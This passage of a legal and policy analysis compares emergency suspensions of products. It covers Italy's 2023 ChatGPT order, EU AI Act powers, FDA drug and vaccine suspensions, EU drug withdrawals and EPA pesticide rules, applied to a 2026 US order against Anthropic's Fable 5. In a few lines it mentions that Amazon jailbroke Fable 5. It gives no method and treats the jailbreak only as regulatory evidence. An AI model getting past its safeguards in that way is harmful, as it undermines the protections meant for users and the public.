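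OpenAI could meet the other two conditions after ChatGPT returned. By 15 May, it had to run an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites, and agree its content with the Garante. By 31 May, it had to submit a plan for verifying users' ages, with checks starting by 30 September.

The panel decided that the order would be suspended from the day OpenAI met the first seven conditions. OpenAI therefore knew what it had to do twelve days into the affair, whereas Anthropic in 2026 had to find out through negotiation. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had complied, and ChatGPT came back the same day (ANSA, *ChatGPT available in Italy again*, 2023).

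Most of the changes were notices and forms. OpenAI still had no reliable way to correct what ChatGPT said about a person, so it offered a form for requesting erasure and promised more research. Its age gate relied on the date of birth that new users entered, so any child could get past it by entering a false one. It blocked users under 13 and asked those from 13 to 17 to confirm that a parent had agreed, although the seventh condition was to exclude all minors.

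The Garante's acceptance of a date-of-birth check is hard to reconcile with its claim of urgency. If the lack of age checks was dangerous enough to justify an overnight order, asking users for their date of birth did little to remove the danger. The Garante may reasonably have preferred a weak check at once to a strong one in the autumn, but by the same reasoning it could have given OpenAI two weeks' warning in March.

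OpenAI was slower to meet the remaining conditions. At the end of September, it chose the British company Yoti to verify ages, either by scanning identity documents or by estimating age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years. It handled the campaign less well, buying space in two newspapers and counting a press interview with its technology chief, Mira Murati, towards its obligation. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed the content with it and that the effort would reach too few people. The Garante had expressly kept the option of reimposing the order, but it pursued a fine instead.

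### A fine that did not survive in court

The Garante brought formal charges in January 2024 and received OpenAI's written defence in March. After a hearing in April, it decided on 2 November to fine the company €15 million and require a new six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the leak, had begun training without first showing a legal basis for it, had informed people poorly, had lacked age checks, and had not carried out the campaign required in 2023. The Garante announced the fine that December and said that the amount reflected the company's cooperation (Garante Privacy, 2024). OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

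OpenAI appealed to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), which suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, Judge Damiana Colla annulled the decision imposing the fine because the wrong authority had made it.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main European office in one EU country normally answers to that country's authority for data processing that affects several countries. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, and on 15 February 2024 the Irish authority formally recognised it as the company's European base. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date. Colla disagreed, holding that any case still open on that date should have moved to Ireland. She relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together,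 and noted that other national authorities had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland. She therefore did not consider OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal, including whether it had broken the GDPR at all.

The judgment therefore does not show that the 2023 order was a mistake, because Ireland did not yet have the lead role in March 2023, and Colla accepted that even the January 2024 charges were properly brought in Italy. The judgment does not vindicate Stanzione either. It recounts the dispute from the beginning and mentions no court challenge to his order, which OpenAI dealt with by negotiating. Three years after ChatGPT went offline in Italy, no court had decided whether the complaints behind the shutdown were right.

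The court's speed also matters. Colla's court suspended the fine about three months after it was announced, and the company had to put up security meanwhile. That delay is tolerable for a fine, but an appeal at that pace would have been of little use against the order on ChatGPT, which was back in Italy within a month.

To repeat its 2023 order against OpenAI, the Garante would have to use Article 66 of the GDPR, because Ireland's data protection authority now takes the lead on OpenAI. Article 66 lets a national authority act alone in urgent cases, but for no more than three months. The Garante can still issue an order like the 2023 one against a company without a European base. In 2025, it restricted the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek (Garante Privacy, 2026).

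### What Italian programmers lost

Italy's shutdown also let economists measure how a suspension affects users. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied programmers on GitHub, where the time of each contribution is public. They compared the change in Italian users' output after the shutdown with the change in other European countries over the same days. If nothing else affected output only in Italy that week, the difference between the two changes is the effect of losing ChatGPT.

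Kreitmeir and Raschky's first analysis, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), covered more than 8,000 users. Italian output fell by around 50% on the first two working days and then recovered. They also found that Italians turned to tools for bypassing blocks, such as the anonymous browser Tor, which may explain the quick recovery. As a check, they looked at GitHub activities that ChatGPT can't help with, such as adding a member to a project, and found practically no change.

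The 50% figure should not be used as a general estimate. A later version of the paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers more than 36,000 users and compares Italy with Austria, France and Spain from 27 March to 9 April. In this version, less experienced users in Italy produced more and better code after losing ChatGPT, while experienced users became less productive at routine tasks. Beginners may have improved because they no longer wasted time on the chatbot's mistakes. The study period was only two weeks, and the second was the week before Easter.

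A third study, *Beyond Code* (2025), followed developers through the shutdown and return of ChatGPT, using 133,400 weekly observations from Italy and 446,895 from France and Portugal. It found that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by about 6%. Beginners gained most, which contradicts the second study's finding about them. The shutdown probably had a modest effect on average but sharply disrupted some people's work in the first days.

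None of these studies measures the harm to a business whose own product runs on the model. ChatGPT was four months old, so few companies can have depended on it. Italians could also reach the service by connecting through another country, which would not work in a worldwide shutdown like Fable 5's.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The GDPR covers personal data, so it would be of little use against a model that helps people write cyberattacks. The AI Act covers such dangers directly in its rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which developers can build into other products. Providers of the largest models, which count as having "systemic risk", must assess and reduce the dangers. The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office.

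Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider for documents and information. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. To do so, it can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model.

*Article 93* of the AI Act allows the Commission to request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

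The Commission can skip some of the steps. It can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. But the clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", so on a literal reading the most severe measures have the vaguest threshold. A "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand is also optional. In practice, the Commission would struggle to show that withdrawal was necessary if it had never examined the model, and the Charter's proportionality requirement would oblige it to consider milder measures. Still, the legislators could easily have required an evaluation before restriction, withdrawal or recall too.

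If a provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Anthropic's promises to Lutnick in June 2026 had a similar purpose.

The Commission's powers over these models have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, technical discussions with providers remain the AI Office's "first tool of choice", and the office may use its formal powers where those discussions fall short. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* notes that models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model so far.

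### The right to be heard, and its exception

Article 94 of the Act gives these providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products already on sale. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* includes a recital that describes these rights as a safeguard where the Act's own procedures fall short.

Article 18 requires an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure, send it to the company without delay, and say how and by when the company can appeal. Before acting, the authority must give the company at least ten working days to respond. It can skip this step if health, safety or another public interest that the law in question protects makes the measure too urgent for a hearing. In that case, it must hear the company as soon as possible after acting and promptly review its decision.

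This outline is sensible, but "as soon as possible" and "promptly" set no fixed deadline. The authority that made the order also conducts the review. A provider that wants an outside decision has to go to the EU courts in Luxembourg, which can suspend a Commission measure while they consider the case. Drug makers have asked for such suspensions.

The European Commission added detail in July with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August. Most of it concerns evaluations and fines, but Article 5(3) lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. They require a "prima facie finding" of an infringement, meaning that the evidence must point to a breach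 on first examination but need not yet prove it.

This power has a firmer threshold than Article 93, but the regulation sets no maximum length for an interim measure, no date for a hearing and no procedure for lifting the measure. Proceedings for a fine have more detailed safeguards. A provider gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft that Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes. It can request an extension, but its answer is limited to fifty pages, excluding annexes.

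The rules on access to the file show how poorly those safeguards suit an emergency. A provider cannot see the Commission's file until it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document mentioned in them, with business secrets blacked out. Outside lawyers and technical experts who accept confidentiality terms can normally see the rest, except the internal documents of the Commission and its scientific panel. This wait is reasonable for a fine, but the Commission can take a model offline before it has even opened proceedings. The regulation would then keep the file closed for months while the company lost customers, and the company might have only the "exact grounds" that Article 18 guarantees to work with.

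The interim power may also be open to legal challenge. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the AI Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings leading to fines. Neither provision mentions taking a model off the market, so a provider could argue that the Commission cannot give itself that power through procedural rules. The Commission's best answer is that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that the regulation only sets out how to do so quickly. That answer is reasonable, but the regulation provides for orders where Article 93 refers to requests.

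### Amazon's jailbreak in Brussels

If Amazon had reported its jailbreak of Fable 5 to the Commission, and the Commission's powers had already applied, the Commission would have needed more than evidence that the model was dangerous to impose an interim measure. It would also have needed signs that Anthropic had broken the Act, most likely by failing in its duty to reduce systemic risks. One jailbreak is weak evidence of such a breach because every developer's safeguards can fail. The case would be much stronger if Anthropic had learned of a serious bypass and ignored it.

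The Commission would also have been well placed to check the claim. Its rules let it demand access to a model's weights and the computers that run it, and let it require the provider to switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. When choosing outside experts, it must consider their ties over at least the previous twelve months to the provider under investigation and to any other provider, so Amazon's researchers could hardly qualify. However, the Commission does not have to do any of this before imposing an interim measure. If it judged that a breach was apparent, it could lawfully act on Amazon's word and would need independent testing only later.

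### National action against risky systems

Articles 79 to 81 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) give national authorities their own procedure for acting against AI systems, meaning finished products such as a recruitment tool, rather than the underlying models. An authority with sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must first evaluate whether it complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within fifteen working days at most. The authority provisionally bans or restricts the system only if the company fails to do so. Article 80 adds a similar procedure for systems that a company has wrongly classified as not high-risk.

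The authority must then notify the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified. If someone does, the Commission consults the authority and the company and decides within six months of the notification. If it finds the measure justified, the other member states must restrict the system too. Otherwise, the first country must withdraw the measure. For practices that the Act prohibits outright, the periods are thirty and sixty days.

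This arrangement guarantees that someone outside the national authority can overrule it, which neither the June order nor H.R. 9917 offers without a lawsuit. But a company whose product was wrongly banned could wait half a year for a decision. The route is also of limited use for now because the AI Act's July 2026 amendments postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The AI Office can supervise a system when the same company makes both the system and its model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

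### Comparing the Italian and EU procedures

The facts were easier for Stanzione to establish than they would be for the Commission. Anyone could open ChatGPT's website and see that it did not ask for a user's age. The open questions were legal ones, about the basis for training and the need for haste. A dispute over dangerous capabilities depends on tests that outsiders cannot easily repeat, so a first impression is more likely to be wrong. The EU's interim power at least requires both an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage, and Stanzione did not show such a risk in his order.

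OpenAI received the complaints in writing with the order but could not reply beforehand. The AI Act's default of ten working days to reply is better, provided the Commission does not treat every case as urgent. Both procedures leave users out. The Garante's information campaign was about their data rights, not the loss of the service, and the Commission's regulation does not require anyone to warn the businesses that depend on a model.

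The Italian procedure provides stronger review than the AI Act. Stanzione's order would have lapsed if the panel had not backed it within thirty days, and the panel heard OpenAI first. An interim measure under the AI Act stays in force until the Commission or a court ends it. The Garante also handled restoration better. It published a list of conditions, and its order ceased to apply once OpenAI complied, although some of the conditions had little to do with the emergency. The AI Act provides for binding commitments but does not require the Commission to state the conditions for restoring a model.

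The Commission could adopt both Italian features without new legislation by setting an end date in each interim decision and listing the conditions for lifting it. To extend a decision, it would have to hear the provider and then justify the extension. By then, its own testers would have had time to examine the model.

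## Drug suspensions in the United States and Europe

The Commission's emergency powers over AI models are still untested, but governments have removed medicines from sale for decades, and courts in Washington and Luxembourg have reviewed some of those decisions.

### The imminent hazard power

A company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug in the United States. The FDA can withdraw the approval, but it must first offer the company a hearing, and the drug usually stays on sale in the meantime. Congress added a faster route in 1962. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend an approval immediately on finding "an imminent hazard to the public health", under section 505(e) (also cited as 21 U.S.C. 355(e)) of the drug statute, U.S. Congress' *P.L. 75–717* (1938).

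The secretary must then promptly notify the company and offer it an expedited hearing. The statute sets no deadline for the hearing and no end date for the suspension. Its main safeguard is that only the secretary or an acting secretary may use the power, and neither can delegate it to the FDA. The agency's scientists can recommend a suspension, but a cabinet member is accountable for it. That rule alone would not have changed much in June 2026, when a cabinet secretary also made the decision.

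Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Suspension of approval of an abbreviated new drug application*, suspending a drug's approval also suspends approval of its generic versions for the same period. The June order had no similar provision for comparable models from other companies.

### Phenformin in 1977

Phenformin was a pill that controlled blood sugar in adults with diabetes who did not depend on insulin and could not, or would not, eat less. It could also cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of those who developed it. In October 1976, an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended taking the drug off the market. On 22 April 1977, a consumer organisation called the Health Research Group petitioned Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, to declare the drug an imminent hazard.

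Califano took three months to decide. According to *Forsham v. Califano* (D.D.C. 1977), he asked the FDA for its views, and the agency held a public hearing on 13 May where manufacturers, medical associations and diabetes specialists spoke. A week before the hearing, the agency had also begun the ordinary procedure for withdrawing the drug. The FDA sent Califano two reports, and he signed the suspension on 25 July, giving his reasons in an order of at least 58 pages.

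The FDA's drug bureau had combined figures from the manufacturers, foreign research, university medical centres and individual hospitals. It estimated between 0.25 and four cases of lactic acidosis a year for every 1,000 users, which meant between four and sixty deaths a month. It calculated that the death rate was 5 to 80 times that of other widely used drugs known to kill some patients even when used properly. The ordinary withdrawal process could take another six to twelve months. Norway and Canada had already stopped sales, and several large American hospitals had stopped using the drug in their diabetes clinics.

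The highest of these estimates is about sixteen times the lowest, so the bureau knew the size of the danger only roughly. But even the lowest implied about one death a week from a drug that had alternatives, which was enough for Califano to conclude that people would die if he waited.

He considered five factors:

1. how severe the harm could be while the ordinary proceedings ran their course;
2. how likely the drug was to cause that harm in the meantime;
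3. what immediate removal would do to patients already taking the drug, given the other treatments available and the time needed to switch;
4. how likely the ordinary proceedings were to end in withdrawal;
5. whether some other measure could protect the public.

The third factor explains why Califano declared an imminent hazard but allowed ninety days, until 23 October, for general sales to end. He also planned a limited supply for the few patients whose doctors thought the benefits outweighed the risk. By the government's figures, 12 to 180 people might have died in those ninety days if doctors had kept prescribing the drug as before. But suddenly withdrawing a diabetes drug from everyone who relies on it is also dangerous, and doctors who had heard the warning could switch their patients before the deadline.

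### The ruling in *Forsham v. Califano*

Seven diabetes specialists and six of their patients, not the drug's makers, sued in August. They asked Judge Corcoran to block the order while the case continued. He refused on 21 October, two days before sales were to end.

The plaintiffs argued that an imminent hazard meant a crisis. They quoted a 1962 Senate report that reserved the power for "the exceptional case of an emergency", and pointed out that officials had held much of the data for a long time. Corcoran preferred a definition from earlier pesticide cases, which required only a "substantial likelihood that serious harm will be experienced during" a realistic estimate of the time the ordinary procedure would take. Old data could support a finding of imminent hazard if officials had only recently understood it, which the FDA said was the case after the May hearing.

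Under this definition, whether a risk is imminent depends partly on how long the ordinary procedure takes. A slow risk can justify an emergency order if the normal hearing is even slower. That is sensible for a drug that kills a few people every week, but it also makes emergency orders easier to justify for an agency whose hearings are slow. An agency with no ordinary procedure, such as the Commerce Department when it deals with a hosted model, could call almost any continuing risk imminent.

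Corcoran also deferred to the secretary on the science. Respectable experts disagreed over phenformin, but in his view that did not make the secretary's decision arbitrary. He thought the suspension could stand even though other drugs might be just as hazardous. Stronger labels might eventually have reduced the harm, but he did not think this mattered either, because Califano had explained why labels would work too slowly. Corcoran also approved the ninety-day delay and the limited supply. Under the statute, the secretary "may" suspend immediately, and Corcoran thought the power to stop all sales at once included the power to take milder steps.

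The patients' loss gave the judge "the greatest concern" of the injuries the plaintiffs claimed, but he gave it less weight than the deaths the government predicted. On due process, he held that the statute clearly allowed suspension before a hearing as long as the decision was not arbitrary. He added that four of the plaintiffs had spoken at the May hearing and three others had sent written comments. People affected by an emergency order rarely have that much opportunity to comment beforehand.

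The decision is often useful to governments, but it has limits. Corcoran ruled only on whether to block the order temporarily. He had to assume that the bureau's estimates were valid, and he noted that a suspension based on unfounded numbers would arguably be arbitrary. He also refused the government's request to decide the whole case in its favour, because the two sides still disputed important facts. The ordinary procedure took eighteen months, longer than the bureau had predicted, and ended in November 1978, when the FDA withdrew phenformin permanently.

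### Why the power has stayed on the shelf

Phenformin appears to be the only drug that a secretary has ever suspended under section 505(e). Suspension is rarely needed because companies usually stop selling the drug first. The FDA tells a manufacturer what it has found and asks it to stop sales, and most manufacturers agree. A company that refuses risks lawsuits from patients who are later harmed, and doctors may stop prescribing the drug anyway. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in September 2004 after its own trial linked the drug to heart attacks and strokes. Pfizer withdrew a similar painkiller, Bextra, in April 2005 at the FDA's request.

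The FDA also has milder tools, such as warnings to doctors, new labels and restricted distribution. When a company refuses to cooperate and the danger is not acute, the agency can use the slow withdrawal procedure. It proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in October 2020 after a large trial found no benefit. The manufacturer contested the proposal, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

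Officials made a similar informal request to Anthropic in June 2026, but Anthropic could not see what evidence they had. Drug companies must collect reports of side effects and send them to the FDA, so the company and the agency have much the same evidence when the FDA makes a request.

Voluntary withdrawal is quick and cheap, and it avoids a dispute over evidence, but it leaves no findings for a court to review. A company that gives in to an excessive FDA request has no decision to appeal.

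### The suspension of Ixchiq

The FDA has a second suspension power, which covers biologics (vaccines and other medicines made from living material). It used this power on 22 August 2025 against Ixchiq, the French company Valneva's vaccine for chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and joint pain that can last for years. The vaccine contains a live, weakened form of the virus. The FDA had approved it in November 2023 because it made people produce antibodies, on condition that later trials showed it prevented the disease.

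The legal test for suspending a biologics licence is looser than for drugs. *Suspension of license* (21 CFR 601.6) requires only "reasonable grounds to believe" that a ground for revoking the licence exists and that it creates a danger to health. The danger need not be imminent, and a cabinet member does not have to sign the suspension. The FDA gave the power to issue suspension notices to the director and deputy directors of its biologics centre (Federal Register, 1999).

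Reports of serious illness after vaccination, many involving older people, had been accumulating since 2024. In May 2025 the FDA recommended a pause for people aged 60 and over. On 6 August it lifted the pause and approved a stronger label, which advised most American travellers against the vaccine. Vinayak Prasad, the director at the time, suspended the licence sixteen days later.

Prasad's *Suspension of Biologics License 1909* describes a search on 15 August that found four more serious cases, all from abroad. The important case was that of a 55-year-old man with high blood pressure, whose fever, headache and sensitivity to light could have indicated meningitis or encephalitis. The man, who was recovering, was the seventh person under 65 in the file, and Prasad took his case as further evidence that severe reactions could happen at any age covered by the licence.

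By then the file contained 32 serious cases, with 21 hospitalisations and three deaths. Five patients had tested positive for the vaccine strain of the virus, including one who died of encephalitis. This is strong evidence that the vaccine can cause serious illness, but much weaker evidence that anything had changed since 6 August, when the FDA already knew about 28 of the 32 cases, including six in people under 65.

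Prasad also relied on a comparison of benefits and risks that FDA staff had made in July, before the agency lifted the pause. The staff considered travellers aged 12 to 64 who spend six months in an outbreak like the one on the French island of Réunion. For every 100,000 doses, they expected the vaccine to prevent 41 hospitalisations and cause 485 serious adverse events. But the reports in Prasad's memo come to about 21 serious cases per 100,000 doses in people under 65. He correctly notes that such reports usually undercount, but the memo does not explain why the staff's estimate is more than twenty times higher. If the lower figure were close to the truth, the vaccine might do more good than harm on a long trip into an outbreak.

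There were still fair reasons to stop sales. Healthy people take vaccines, so they can expect a higher standard of safety than patients with a serious disease. Nobody had yet shown directly that Ixchiq prevented chikungunya, and another vaccine was available. The case for suspending it without a prior hearing is weaker, because the new label had already discouraged most travellers from taking it.

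Valneva had about a day's notice. The FDA telephoned on 21 August to ask whether the company would stop distribution voluntarily, and Valneva gave no sign that it would. The suspension took effect at 1:35 pm the next day. The letter confirmed a telephone call, gave the legal ground and summarised the evidence, including the case of the 55-year-old (FDA, 2025). The agency also published its reasons the same day in a notice to doctors and patients (FDA, 2025). Anthropic received far less detail in June 2026 than Valneva did in the FDA's letter.

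Valneva had limited ways to respond to the letter. The FDA said it would propose permanent withdrawal unless the company asked within ten working days to put that question on hold, and a hold would have left the suspension in force. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedure for hearings* requires a hearing on a suspended licence to move quickly, but only once the agency has granted one, and it sets no number of days.

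The rule on restoring licences fits this kind of product badly. Under *Licenses; reissuance* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the FDA may reinstate a licence when the company shows "compliance with requirements" and passes any necessary inspection. A company with a contaminated factory knows it must clean the factory. Valneva's problem was the weakened virus in its vaccine, which it could not change or replace without making a different product. It could only produce better evidence or accept a narrower group of users, and the rule does not specify how much of either would be enough. The developer of a model with a dangerous capability would face the same difficulty.

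### How the Ixchiq case ended

Five months later, Valneva (2026) was still waiting to hear more about its formal response to the suspension. The FDA then suspended the company's permission to run American trials while it investigated a new case abroad, in a younger adult who had received three vaccines at once. Valneva considered a link to Ixchiq plausible but unproven. On 19 January 2026, it announced it was giving up the American licence.

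The FDA's *Biologics License Voluntary Revocation/Release of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitment* (2026) ended the licence ten days later and released Valneva from the studies the agency had required. One was a randomised trial that would have monitored at least 10,000 vaccinated people for severe reactions. Valneva says it still intends to carry out its planned studies, subject to talks with regulators, but the FDA can no longer require the research most likely to show whether the suspension was right.

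Regulators elsewhere have disagreed about the same vaccine. The European Medicines Agency and Health Canada reviewed its safety and kept it on the market with revised product information. Britain revoked its authorisation in October 2026, based on data that Valneva says were already known. The company disputes that decision too but did not appeal, because it had sold very little there. It also reports that Brazil has vaccinated more than 61,000 adults under 60 without finding a new safety problem. Valneva has an interest in reporting this, but if the figure is right, it exceeds the number of doses given worldwide before the suspension.

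No court examined Prasad's decision, though the law firm Morgan Lewis thought one might. Its *Vaccine Suspension* (2025) describes such orders as legally vulnerable because they are sudden, severe and rare, and because no company had challenged one since the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The firm also pointed out that a suspension gives the FDA great leverage to obtain a "voluntary" withdrawal, which is roughly what happened. Valneva estimated that Americans had received only about 23,000 doses, so a long lawsuit would probably have cost more than the market was worth. Health Affairs' *FDA Vaccine Suspensions* places the decision within a broader change in American vaccine policy, which makes the lack of an independent review more regrettable.

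### Europe's slimming drugs

In 2000, the European Commission wanted to withdraw a group of old appetite suppressants related to amphetamine, including amfepramone and phentermine, because it had come to see their approval as a mistake by current standards. It did not treat this as an emergency, but the same article of European drug law then set the conditions for both suspending and withdrawing a drug, so the resulting court cases bear on how much evidence either step requires.

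In 1996, the Commission reviewed these drugs and kept them on the market with tighter instructions that limited treatment to three months. Three years later, its scientific committee concluded that they did not work. The committee had adopted a new criterion that required obesity drugs to be effective in the long term. On 9 March 2000, the Commission ordered member states to withdraw the approvals, and national authorities did so. Artegodan, a German company that sold amfepramone as Tenuate Retard, sued along with several other manufacturers.

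They won in November 2002. In *Artegodan GmbH and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2002), case T-74/00, the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) annulled the withdrawals. It held that the Commission had no power to make them and that, even if it did, it had not met the conditions for using that power.

Only the second reason matters for the evidentiary threshold. The Court of First Instance accepted that public health comes first and that an authority may remove a drug without settling every scientific doubt. But its summary said that "a mere change in the consensus" about a drug's efficacy was not enough without new data. A later judgment, reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, states more exactly that a new scientific criterion can justify withdrawal only if it rests on new data or information, or if someone has identified a new potential risk.

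The court's rule protects companies from officials who change their minds about facts they already had. But regulators approved many older drugs on thin evidence, and doctors have since learned that a few weeks of weight loss do little for a chronic condition. Under the rule, such a drug can stay on sale until somebody pays for a new study, which its manufacturer has little reason to do. It would probably be better to let an authority raise its standards for everyone but give existing products time to meet them. Legislators usually handle new rules this way, and it requires no emergency power.

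Applied to a frontier model, the rule would separate new information from new criteria, which were mixed together in June 2026. Amazon's report was new information, whatever its value, but officials also reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which was a new criterion.

### The appeal and the claim for damages

The Commission appealed and asked for the withdrawals to stay in force during the appeal. In *Commission of the European Communities v Artegodan GmbH and Others* (2003), the president of the European Court of Justice found no urgency, unsurprisingly, since the drugs had been in use for decades.

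The European Court of Justice dismissed the main appeal, case C-39/03 P, on 24 July 2003. Its *Judgment of the Court (Full Court)* (2003) dealt only with the first reason. Member states had originally approved these drugs under their own national procedures, and the court held that the Commission could not use the provision it had cited to order their withdrawal. That was enough to decide the case, so the court neither confirmed nor rejected the lower court's rule that withdrawal requires new evidence.

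German officials cancelled their own withdrawal in October 2003, and Artegodan began selling Tenuate Retard again that November, according to an opinion prepared for the European Court of Justice. Sales resumed three years and eight months after the Commission's decision and almost a year after the company first won. In June 2004, the company asked the Commission for €1,652,926.19 in compensation.

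The General Court rejected Artegodan's claim for damages against the Commission in March 2010 (case T-429/05). It held that the rules dividing powers between the Commission and the member states are not meant to protect individual companies, so Artegodan could not recover damages on the ground that the wrong authority had acted. The conditions for withdrawing a drug do protect companies, but EU law also requires a company to show a "sufficiently serious" breach. The court found that the Commission's error did not meet that standard because the law was complicated and no earlier case had settled it. The European Court of Justice dismissed Artegodan's appeal in April 2012 (case C-221/10 P).

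Under this reasoning, companies are least likely to be compensated where the law is newest. The first company to suffer a mistaken suspension under the AI Act would be challenging powers that no court has interpreted, so the Commission could make the same excuse. Legislators can provide for compensation, as Congress did for some suspended pesticides.

### How natalizumab came back

None of these cases is a good model for restoring a suspended product. Phenformin never returned, nor did Ixchiq in the United States, and Tenuate Retard came back because of a court ruling, without new evidence about the drug. Natalizumab (Tysabri) shows how a product can return while its danger remains. Its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, withdrew it after consulting the FDA, so again no regulator had to issue an order.

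The FDA approved natalizumab in November 2004 for multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the brain and spinal cord. The drug works by keeping immune cells out of them. On 28 February 2005, its manufacturers stopped sales and all trials because two trial patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills or severely disables people. One of the two had died. PML is caused by a common virus that healthy immune systems keep under control, and both patients had taken natalizumab with another drug that affects the immune system.

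The companies then looked for cases that doctors had missed. They found a third, a man who had taken natalizumab for Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, and had died in 2003. His doctors had thought he had a brain tumour. A team led by the neuroradiologist Tarek Yousry then examined 3,116 people who had taken the drug in trials, 91% of those who had received it recently. The researchers used medical histories, physical examinations, brain scans and tests for the virus, and referred 44 suspicious cases to an expert panel. The panel ruled out PML in 43 and lacked the data to decide on the last.

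From three confirmed cases, the team estimated the risk at about 1 in 1,000 over an average of eighteen monthly doses, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 2.8 in 1,000. The reanalysis gave doctors and patients a rough measure of the danger and indicated that a large number of hidden cases was unlikely, though it did not show that the drug was safe.

In March 2006, patients told an FDA advisory committee that they wanted the option of taking natalizumab, and the committee unanimously recommended bringing it back. The FDA agreed on 5 June, just over fifteen months after the withdrawal. It recommended the drug mainly for people who had not done well on other treatments, and generally without other drugs that affect the immune system.

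It also required a restricted programme called TOUCH. Only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres could supply the drug, and every patient had to enrol after being told about the risk of PML. A nurse had to ask about new symptoms before each monthly infusion. Doctors had to see their patients three and six months after the first dose, then every six months, and report any case of PML, other serious infection or death.

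Each of these conditions addressed the danger that had led to the withdrawal, unlike some of Lutnick's terms for Anthropic. The FDA also accepted that a few patients would die of PML. Natalizumab would still be off the market if the agency had required that it never cause the infection. The equivalent requirement for an AI model would be a safeguard that nobody can bypass.

The risk was higher than the first estimate, though within its range. By the end of February 2012, doctors had confirmed 212 cases of PML among about 99,600 patients worldwide, or 2.1 in 1,000, according to a study led by Gary Bloomgren of Biogen Idec. Of the patients with PML, 46 had died.

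Patients' individual risks differed greatly from the average. Patients whose blood showed no sign of past infection with the virus had a risk of 0.09 in 1,000 or less. The risk was about 11 in 1,000 for those who had been infected, had previously taken immune-suppressing drugs, and had used natalizumab for more than two years. The 2006 reanalysis could not have found the effect of long use, because few patients had yet taken the drug for two years. Doctors can now test for the virus before treatment and reconsider the drug as a patient's risk grows.

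## Emergency suspension of pesticides

The pesticide cases that Judge Corcoran relied on in the phenformin dispute arose under a law with much more detailed procedures than the drug statute. To sell a pesticide in the United States, a company must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency can cancel a registration if the product's risks outweigh its benefits, but the company can demand a formal hearing first. EPA assumes that a contested cancellation takes at least eighteen months. Congress gave the agency two ways to stop sales in the meantime, one with a hearing beforehand and one without.

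### Two kinds of suspension

The U.S. Code's *Administrative review; suspension* (7 U.S.C. 136d) requires EPA to notify the company before an ordinary suspension and to include its findings of an imminent hazard. The company has five days to request a hearing, which must begin within five days of the request. Once all the evidence has been presented, the presiding officer has ten days to recommend a decision and the head of EPA has seven days to make it. The pesticide stays on sale until that decision. The law does not limit how long presenting the evidence may take, and EPA expects the whole procedure to last about four months. If the company does not request a hearing, the suspension takes effect and no court can review it.

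If EPA finds an emergency that leaves no time for a hearing, it can suspend the pesticide immediately and without warning. The company can then have the same expedited hearing while the order is in force. The order expires if EPA does not start cancellation proceedings within 90 days. This deadline commits the agency to proving that the product should be removed permanently, though the suspension can last until the cancellation case ends. Lutnick's order against Anthropic did not commit the Commerce Department to any further action.

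A company can challenge an emergency order in a federal district court without waiting for the hearing. A farmer or other user can do so only if a company that holds a registration agrees. The judge may ask whether the order was arbitrary, capricious or an abuse of discretion, and whether EPA followed the required procedures. The judge can only grant a stay, and the order remains in force without one.

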